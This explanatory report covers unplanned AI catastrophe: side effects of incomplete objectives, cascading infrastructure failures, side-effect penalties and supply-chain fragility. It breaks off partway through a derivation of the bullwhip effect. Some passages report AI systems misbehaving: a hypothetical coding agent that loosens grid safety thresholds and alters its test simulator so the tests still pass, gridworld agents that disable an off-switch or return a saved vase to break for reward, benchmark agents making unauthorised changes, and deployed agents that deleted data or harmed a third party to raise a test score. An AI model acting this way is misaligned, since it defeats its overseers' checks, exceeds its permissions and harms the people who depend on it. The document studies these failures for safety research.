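# Unplanned AI catastrophe: how side effects, cascading failures and environmental damage could cause disaster without hostile intent

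## What an unplanned AI catastrophe is

An unplanned AI catastrophe is a very large harm that artificial intelligence (AI) helps cause but that no person or AI system intended. It would arise as a side effect of AI systems pursuing other goals, or from how those systems connect to one another and to the services people depend on. Researchers discuss it under several names, including accident risk, structural risk and systemic risk, and they disagree about which cases count.

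*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a fictional electricity company, Enercorp, that uses software called OptiVolt2 to set how hard each of its power plants runs. The software is meant to keep production steady and exploit local differences in price. During a record heat wave, demand and prices soar, and OptiVolt2 earns the company huge profits by ramping its plants up and down in quick succession, without accounting for wear. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, the grid becomes unstable, and blackouts follow, even though nobody attacked the grid and the software did what Enercorp bought it to do.

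### The links in the chain

An objective is the quantity or goal that a system is built or told to pursue. OptiVolt2's objective was steady and profitable production. Profit was a proxy, a measurable stand-in that captures only part of what people want. Customers want electricity next month as well as today, and next month's supply depends on the condition of the turbines. The wear was a side effect, a change that results from pursuing the objective but is not part of it. OptiVolt2 is also an agent, because it acts through machines. Agents may also act through software tools or accounts, but a chatbot that only wrote advice for the control room would not be an agent.

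Electricity is part of critical infrastructure, the services that others depend on, along with water, communications, transport, food supply, health care and payments. These services cope with failures by using spare capacity, which is stock, staff, time or equipment that isn't needed in normal conditions. A utility with idle turbines and repair crews on call can handle a few breakdowns, but dozens at once are harder to manage. If the same software drives many turbines past the same limit, they may break together. This is a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail because they share a weakness, without one causing the next. If the surviving plants then take on the lost load and shut down too, the result is a cascading failure, which spreads because each broken part overloads or disables others. Tight coupling, a design in which one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there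 is no time to intervene, makes a cascade hard to stop. The danger that the whole grid will fail, rather than a single turbine, is a systemic risk.

If the weather had broken in the fourth week, Enercorp would have had a near miss, which is an event that does limited harm but would have done much more under slightly different conditions. To discuss environmental harm, we also need the economists' term "rebound effect". If software made electricity cheaper to supply and customers responded by using more of it, the extra consumption would cancel part or all of the saving.

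### Where intent draws the line

The simplest test for whether an AI catastrophe is unplanned comes from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They consider events that kill all or almost all humans, and call an event unintentional if no intent to kill underlies it. They sort the other events by whether a state, an institution, individuals, or AI itself intended the killing.

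Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which collateral deaths count as murder if they result from an intentional killing. Under their test, a war in which automated drones escalate until nearly everyone is dead counts as intentional, and is therefore excluded, even if no government wanted that outcome. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since their unintentional story, in which most people starve after a machine economy abandons farming, also has machines killing violent protesters as pests.

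For harms short of extinction, the test has to cover harm in general rather than only killing, and it must also require that AI contributed. The computer outages of November 2026 show how both parts apply. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported a cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system, which falls outside the subject because it was deliberate. A classified communications network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also went offline that month. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to urgent security fixes for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, in which AI had recently helped to find flaws. The NSA cited scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage was unplanned and AI was among its causes, though it was far from a catastrophe. Microsoft denied that AI had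 any part in its own worldwide outage. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that the causes of the disruptions remained unclear, although US officials and security specialists suspected hurried patching.

An AI system can also cause unintended harm without malfunctioning, as OptiVolt2 did while performing its job very well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of a risk. A model can do damage by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they do not want.

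### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly sorted risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, while accidents involved systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the tool or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions, and how existing incentives shape the technology.

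Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway system of 1914 as an illustration. According to a prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example helps explain the idea but is weak evidence for it.

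A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 is better evidence. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

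The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so "structural" may not name a separate class of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, describes it as primarily a way of looking at risk. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help.

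### Routes to harm that need no malice

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from accountability instead. They adapt the fault tree, a tool with which safety engineers work backwards from a failure through a series of questions whose answers cover every case. Given that AI has harmed society on a large scale, is there a unified group accountable for creating it? If so, did its creators expect a major impact, did they foresee a substantial risk, and did they intend harm? Four of the resulting six types involve no intent to harm. (The remaining two are weaponisation by criminals and by states.)

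Critch and Russell use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where no unified group exists. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. It is doubtful that the trading programs of 2010 count as AI, so the case is best read as an analogy.

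Newer work suggests that AI agents could make it even harder to tell who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on published literature and interviews, describes how teams and layers of management dilute accountability until no single actor is answerable. It adds that AI agents lengthen the chain when they create other agents to do part of the work. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility of a large amount of economic activity with no responsible entity behind it. A milder version of the problem appeared in November 2026, when Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, asked who answers for a botched security fix when a person approved it without proper checks, an AI tool may have exaggerated the danger, and managers may have been pressing for speed.

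An AI system can also have a bigger impact than its creators expected. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that helps people talk through stress. It does well in a six-month trial, is free to download, and spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The trial had not recruited groups of friends. When the bot advises whole circles of friends to distance themselves from their stressors, they take the advice more seriously than isolated users did, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. Similarly, a bot can safely send one person to Central Park for lunch, but sending a million people there would cause a crush.

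Worse-than-expected impacts come from products whose makers wanted a large effect but got a harmful one. In another story, an email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it drafts. Its makers measure how much people use it but never ask how they feel. Users send more of the drafts when the assistant has made them nervous about the recipient, so over several years the product makes a large part of the population more anxious and distrustful.

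In wilful indifference, creators foresee harm as a side effect and carry on. In the story for this type, a company's automated testing system arrives at a strategy that gains users by making them cause each other problems that only the company's tools solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes because the strategy is profitable, and outside auditors cannot understand the system.

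These invented stories show where harm could come from, but not how likely it is. The scheme covers every possible case, but that is not evidence of likelihood either. Critch and Russell point out that sorting AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as exhaustive.

### The dispute over "accident"

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a January 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes the older division of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into accident and misuse. The post predicts that AI will be deployed negligently by default, as with any unregulated technology that can do great harm to outsiders. It argues that calling the outcome an accident makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. It also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though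 most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. A later addition to the post explains that its main target was the pairing of the two words as if they covered every case.

Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it sounds to him more like an accusation. He said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter cited the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame in its report on the nuclear plant's failure. Substitutes such as "recklessness risk" have problems too, because an engineer who does not feel reckless at work may conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. One commenter critical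 of "accident" observed that road safety specialists are giving the word up because it sounds like an excuse.

Much of this disagreement is about connotations, and both sides can find everyday usage that supports them. The underlying factual question is whether safety depends mainly on more careful developers or on changing the pressures they work under. The Uber case suggests that the pressures matter a good deal.

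A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses grades from law to separate fault from intent. Besides plain intent, it lists oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance of harm that the person should have known about) and accident in the narrow sense (nobody could have been expected to know). This report excludes harm that someone sought but covers recklessness, negligence and blameless accident, so an unplanned catastrophe may or may not be someone's fault. Oblique intent is harder to classify, since a court may treat a consequence as intended if the defendant knew that it was practically certain. This report still counts the harm done by Critch and Russell's indifferent company as unplanned, because the company seeks profit rather than the harm.

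### How AI systems fail

Arnold and Toner kept the word "accident" and sorted accidents by type of technical failure. A robustness failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected input makes a system malfunction. In an earlier episode of the Enercorp story, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally releases simulated data showing a huge surplus of power, and within seconds the company's software shuts down several major plants. A specification failure occurs when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator meant, as OptiVolt2 did. In another scenario, navigation apps fail this way when they detect little traffic in streets that residents have evacuated and send drivers into the path of a wildfire.

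An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Arnold and Toner imagine software that distributes New York's ambulances among hospitals and, on 1 January, begins sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but leave it alone because its strange decisions have always turned out well.

The brief also lists conditions that make severe accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complex systems whose parts depend on each other in opaque ways, systems that act too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model in use at once. Few of these are unique to AI. The brief's example of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which uses no machine learning. Arnold and Toner argue that AI warrants special concern because it will be far more widespread than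 space shuttles or nuclear plants, and because people come to trust it implicitly.

Their category of robustness covers more than unplanned catastrophes, because it includes deliberate deception, such as insurgents painting school buses so that targeting software mistakes them for enemy vehicles. They based most of their scenarios on real incidents, but the AI accidents they could document in 2021 were much smaller: car crashes, wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, a racially biased algorithm for identifying high-risk hospital patients, and harmful content, promoted by social media algorithms, that contributed to violence.

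### A ladder of scale

Four rungs separate harms of that size from the worst that writers on AI have in mind.

| Rung | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Local incident | Harm to particular people, an organisation or a region | The Uber crash of 2018 |
| National disaster | Deaths or loss of critical infrastructure that strain a whole country | Enercorp's blackouts, if they spread nationwide (fiction) |
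| Global catastrophe | Harm to a large part of humanity, with recovery still possible | The influenza pandemic of 1918 (no AI involved) |
| Extinction | The death of all humans | Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story (fiction) |

The boundaries are rough. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Chin's definition includes events that kill several million people or severely disrupt the global social and political order. There is no comparable figure for a national disaster, and national reach alone does not make an event one. In November 2026, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, but this was not a disaster. Many writers also use the term existential risk, which covers extinction and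 any other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Almost all documented harm from AI has been local. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. More cases like these would not show that AI could cause a larger disaster, because each increase in scale requires something further to go wrong. A local failure becomes a national disaster only if it spreads beyond one operator and exhausts the reserves of the others. To become global, it must also spread to countries with different equipment and outlast the help that unaffected places can send. To cause extinction, it would have to reach every surviving community. The flash crash is evidence that interacting algorithms can destroy a great deal of value in minutes, but it is poor evidence that such losses would last, because people reversed them.

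The lack of recorded severe incidents does little to show that the risk is low. The conditions for a disaster may not have coincided yet, and harm that accumulates slowly may never appear in a database of incidents.

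## How pursuing an incomplete goal causes side effects

OptiVolt2 wore out Enercorp's turbines because its objective did not include their condition. Computer scientists call this the problem of negative side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a robot that learns by trial and error and earns a numerical reward for moving a box across a room. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its way when that is the quickest route. The designers could deduct points for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

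If a robot's objective covers only the box it has to move, it gives everything else in the room a value of zero, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them. A change that ignores their preferences will more often make those surroundings worse than better.

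The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those remaining variables.

Indifference alone would not produce extremes, since a robot that is indifferent to a vase may simply miss it. The extremes come from competition for resources. When several variables draw on the same limited supply of money, time, land or energy, whatever goes to a neglected variable could have gone to the objective instead. (A delivery company that measures only cost per parcel has the same reason to run down its stocks.)

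*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cautions that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious. The claim is likely to hold if the system pushes some variables to unusually high or low values, but it may not if those variables need only reach plausible values. A factory system told to make as many widgets as possible can use all the steel it can get, whereas one told to make a hundred may stop at a hundred. Many commercial objectives, including profit, are open-ended.

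### A worked example

Suppose a power company has ten hours of staff time each day to divide between running its plant (a hours) and maintaining it (b hours), so a + b = 10. Let the true value of the split be U = ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, grows more and more slowly as a quantity increases, and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. An extra hour of maintenance is therefore worth much more when the plant gets almost none than when it gets plenty. Now suppose the company gives its scheduling system a proxy that counts only a.

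| Running the plant, a (the proxy) | Maintenance, b | True value, U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | about −2.3 |

If the company starts at a = 2, the system does some good at first, raising U until the hours are evenly split. By a = 8, U is back where it began, and after that the losses accelerate. Moving a from 9.9 to 9.99 improves the proxy by less than 1% but lowers true value by about 2.3 units, five times the gain from a = 2 to a = 5. A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

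Setting a minimum for the neglected variable changes the outcome. If the law required three hours of maintenance a day, the system would stop at a = 7, where U is about 3.04. That is below the best possible value but better than the starting point.

### When any incomplete objective becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint function C also rises with each attribute, and only states where C ≤ 0 are feasible, so the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or raises it without limit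 if it has none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could still convert a little of a missing attribute into one that the proxy counts, and score higher. They point out that such a state need not be bad, since that depends on what the lower bound is.

Under the main theorem, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy is certain to bring utility down to that level or below if any one attribute that the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts. It holds exactly when the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every value of u. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible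 or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this. The staffing example meets the condition if one measures a and b by their logarithms.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only the first two, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The system eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the designers pick.

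The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot is powerful enough to push it to its limit. It describes where the process ends but not how long it takes, and most real systems run out of power, money or permission long before they reach that point. It also requires at least one neglected attribute that can fall a very long way. The food supply has much more room to fall disastrously than the diversity of a news feed does, but a system would have to control a large share of that supply to drive it near the bottom. The size of the possible harm therefore depends on what the system controls as well as on what its objective leaves out.

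Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent these side effects. The first is to have the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that a gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a long and unknown list of things. The second is to have people watch the robot and revise its proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might sacrifice an enormous amount of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, each small step is an improvement. The robot also must not obstruct people's corrections or change the world faster than people can react. Enercorp had almost five weeks to revise OptiVolt2's objective, but it had little reason to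 try as long as the profits kept coming.

### Could designers write a complete objective?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that, for a sufficiently capable system, adding everything the objective omits would take more information than anyone could supply. The argument applies to objectives defined only by outcomes, whether engineers write them by hand or derive them from human feedback.

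One definition of catastrophe sets a threshold between the performance of two robots. A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. Performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic, so under this definition random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence at pursuing an arbitrary objective.

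Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between performance at the safety threshold and performance under an arbitrary objective. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p makes the bound much larger, because any particular safe outcome will usually be unattainable, so the designer must list many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

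Their example is a hypothetical coding agent at an electricity company. Its proxy goal is to keep the number of outages low and have its code pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now looks more reliable but is in much greater danger of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could rule out this trick once they noticed it, but there are too many others to exclude in advance.

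The proof is less conclusive than the example. It assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad would teach the agent nothing about a similar blackout the next day. Human preferences are much more regular. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the bound stays enormous if a whole cluster is about as hard to attain as any single outcome in it. That condition is doubtful for broad clusters, because some future in which the grid runs normally will nearly always be attainable, even if no exact future is. The bound is then much smaller.

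They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even a poor objective can improve things if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. In the staffing example, a scheduler that stopped at a = 5 would have done only good. Developers already apply limits of this sort when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop training early. However, a weaker optimiser also produces less of the value people built it for.

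### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to leave the objective incomplete and penalise change, but this is harder than it looks. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state would resist changes made by people and even natural ones. Basing the penalty on the robot's control over its surroundings doesn't work either. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives its owner only one bit of control, because the only choice is whether to press it.

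*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty β × d from the task reward, where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state and β sets the penalty's weight. With a suitable weight, an agent should walk around a vase, since breaking it saves only a little time, but should still break eggs to make an omelette, since the reward for that is large.

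The choice of baseline matters a lot. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, some penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, many versions of the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Both problems disappeared when the penalty compared the immediate and later consequences of the agent's latest action with those of doing nothing at that one step.

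The choice of deviation measure, d, matters too. If d records only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases receives the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Pushing a box into a corner closes off every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

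Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a modified reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × ( Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ) / ( Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) )

In this formula, s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The designers also supply auxiliary goals, numbered by i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Σᵢ sums over all the auxiliary goals. The numerator is the total change in the agent's ability to achieve other things, the denominator puts this change on a common scale, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

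Suppose the agent has one auxiliary goal, on which it could earn 10 if it did nothing, 9 if it pushed a crate aside, and 4 if it pushed the crate into a corner. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.07 for pushing the crate aside and about 0.40 for pushing it into the corner. The agent will take the slightly longer route and push the crate aside unless the corner route earns at least 0.33 more reward.

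The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. The designers included gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, which would make it better able to achieve almost any goal. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, and found that five were enough in the crate test. Their explanation is that the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals usually preserves its ability to achieve the right one.

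They compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent and an earlier version of relative reachability in five gridworlds:

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
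| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and AUP's way of counting gains. The version of AUP that passed all five could plan ahead with an exact model of its world. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test.

AUP had mixed results in a larger environment. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced computer-generated levels in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules, and its baseline agents performed their tasks well while causing large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife and measured damage to green cells, which did not affect the task reward. In the most chaotic task, the AUP agent caused 39% as much damage as an agent without a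 penalty and earned 11% more reward. In a task that involved removing red cells, however, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, and a cruder penalty on any change to the cells did much better. When the researchers made AUP's penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

These grids are far simpler than the environment of an agent that handles a company's email and servers. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. AUP avoids that calculation, but it needs reliable estimates of what the agent could achieve after each action, and those are hard to learn in an open-ended environment. Both methods also need a harmless way of doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and a penalty that compares each action with a crash will overlook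 smaller damage. Much ordinary office work is also irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and a penalty on lost options cannot by itself distinguish an email the user asked for from one the agent should not have sent.

### Tests of language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually take their goal from a request in words, which is also incomplete. Someone who asks an assistant to move a meeting seldom adds that it should leave the rest of the calendar alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark that measures how often agents do more than the user authorised. Its 201 office tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each contains a trap, such as two emails that fit the user's description or an internal ticket linked to a customer's complaint. A program replays every change the agent made and compares it with a list of the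 changes the request allowed.

Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included such a change. A test that measured only task completion would have counted these runs as successes. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects outside the user's workspace, such as a message to an external recipient.

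The 12.8% figure combines two kinds of task. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question. These tasks had no goal conditions, so every run counted as successful, including the 38.8% in which the agent made a change without asking, against its instructions. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate in ordinary use could well be lower, because the designers built a trap into every task.

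Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when the task involved linked items, such as a recurring series of meetings (22.1%), or related records in several tools (21.0%), as when the item stood alone (9.4%). This is worrying for the use of agents in infrastructure, where very little stands alone. The rate also varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Being good at the task evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid unauthorised changes, but the gap suggests that developers can reduce them.

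SABENCH measures breaches of permission and does not assess how much harm they would do. It also does not test the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, since the agents were not draining a shared resource to raise a score. Most of the failures look like guesswork or excessive helpfulness. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar weakness in small models trained to use tools. When a request named an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant. The paper also notes that a widely used standard for connecting agents to software has labels that mark a tool as destructive, but they are only advisory. Such a label will not stop an agent that has permission to delete things.

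### Incidents in deployed systems

In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. Press sources blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, while Amazon blamed access permissions. Both could be right, because an agent can only damage what it has access to, and excessive access does no harm until someone or something uses it. AI's share of the blame depends on whether a human engineer with the same access would have done the same thing. If so, this was an ordinary operating failure that happened to involve an AI tool. If Kiro took a drastic step that an engineer would have avoided, the interruption was a side effect of the kind that Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

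The deletion of a database at the company PocketOS in April 2026 raises the same question of whether to blame the AI agent that deleted the data or the people and systems that made it possible. Better safeguards would help either way. Neither case shows a system pushing a neglected variable to its extreme, and the direct damage was to one spending tool and one company's records. A similar mistake could cause a national disaster only if hospitals, utilities or banks could not work without the lost system and had no way to restore it in time.

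An incident in July 2026 fits the theory better because OpenAI's agents harmed a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face, in pursuit of a test score.

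## How cutting spare capacity makes supply chains break

A system that minimises cost has an incentive to cut spare stock, which ties up money and warehouse space every day but pays for itself only when something goes wrong. A second supplier usually charges more than the cheapest one, and slack in a delivery schedule sometimes leaves lorries idle. These reserves count only as expenses unless the system's objective includes the protection they provide against disruption.

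Suppose a food wholesaler spends $100,000 a year on keeping two extra weeks of stock. Each year there is a 5% chance of a disruption that would cost the wholesaler $3 million without the stock and nothing with it. The reserve prevents $150,000 in losses a year on average, so it is worth keeping. However, there is about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five years pass without a disruption. In that case, a manager who got rid of the reserve would save $500,000, and the accounts would show no sign of a mistake. Planning software that learned from those accounts could learn to cut the reserve too, and do so at every warehouse at once.

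Even a wholesaler that does this calculation correctly will probably keep too little stock, because the $3 million includes its own losses but not those of the shops that run out of food or the people who depend on those shops.

### Highly optimized tolerance

Companies prepare for the disruptions they expect, such as late deliveries and seasonal peaks. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle argued that such preparation can make a system more fragile to disruptions nobody expected. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid whose squares each hold a tree or are empty. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree on it, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree after the spark.

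If the owner plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until most of them join into a single cluster. Beyond that point, extra trees mostly add to what a fire burns. An owner who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 by adding trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most.

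The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks are common and leave large unbroken stands of trees where they are rare, which makes them vulnerable if the pattern of sparks changes. In a smaller example, a forest has 66 trees on each side of a river, and its owner can build ten firebreaks. Sparks land on the north side 99% of the time. With all ten breaks in the north, that side has eleven blocks of six trees, while the south is one block of 66. The average fire burns 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 66 = 6.6 trees. With five breaks on each side, every block has eleven trees, so every fire burns eleven. The first design is better under these conditions, but if the weather changes and sparks become equally likely on both sides, it loses an average of 36 trees per fire, while the second still loses eleven.

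Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness in their grid. When sparks fell evenly on a forest designed for a different pattern, large fires became more frequent than small ones. The designed forest was also very sensitive to mistakes, because one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets fire through. Randomly planted forests burn more on average but have neither weakness.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, so we cannot use it to judge how fragile a real supply chain is. They also claimed that optimisation produces a power law in the sizes of failures, meaning very large failures are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a later, more general version of the model yields this power law only if one assumes other power laws first. The objection matters for estimating how often huge failures occur,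 but it does not affect the simpler point about firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important of the features they describe.

They mention a remedy common in engineering, which is to aim for less than the peak yield. This means planting fewer trees in the forest than the calculation recommends, or, for the wholesaler, paying for some stock that no forecast can justify.

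### Why orders swing more than sales

Supply chains also need spare stock because they create disturbances of their own. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated a good deal, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. They named this the bullwhip effect.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect must be under one common way of ordering. Take a shop that reviews its stock every week. Its lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving it, is L weeks. The shop forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last p weeks, and sets a target stock of L times that average. Each week it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus any increase in the target:

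order = last week's sales + (new target − old target)

The new and old averages have all but one week in common. Last week's sales enter the average, and the sales of the oldest week drop out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between the two. This gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that dropped out

If sales in different weeks are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the orders is the variance of sales times the sum of the squared coefficients:

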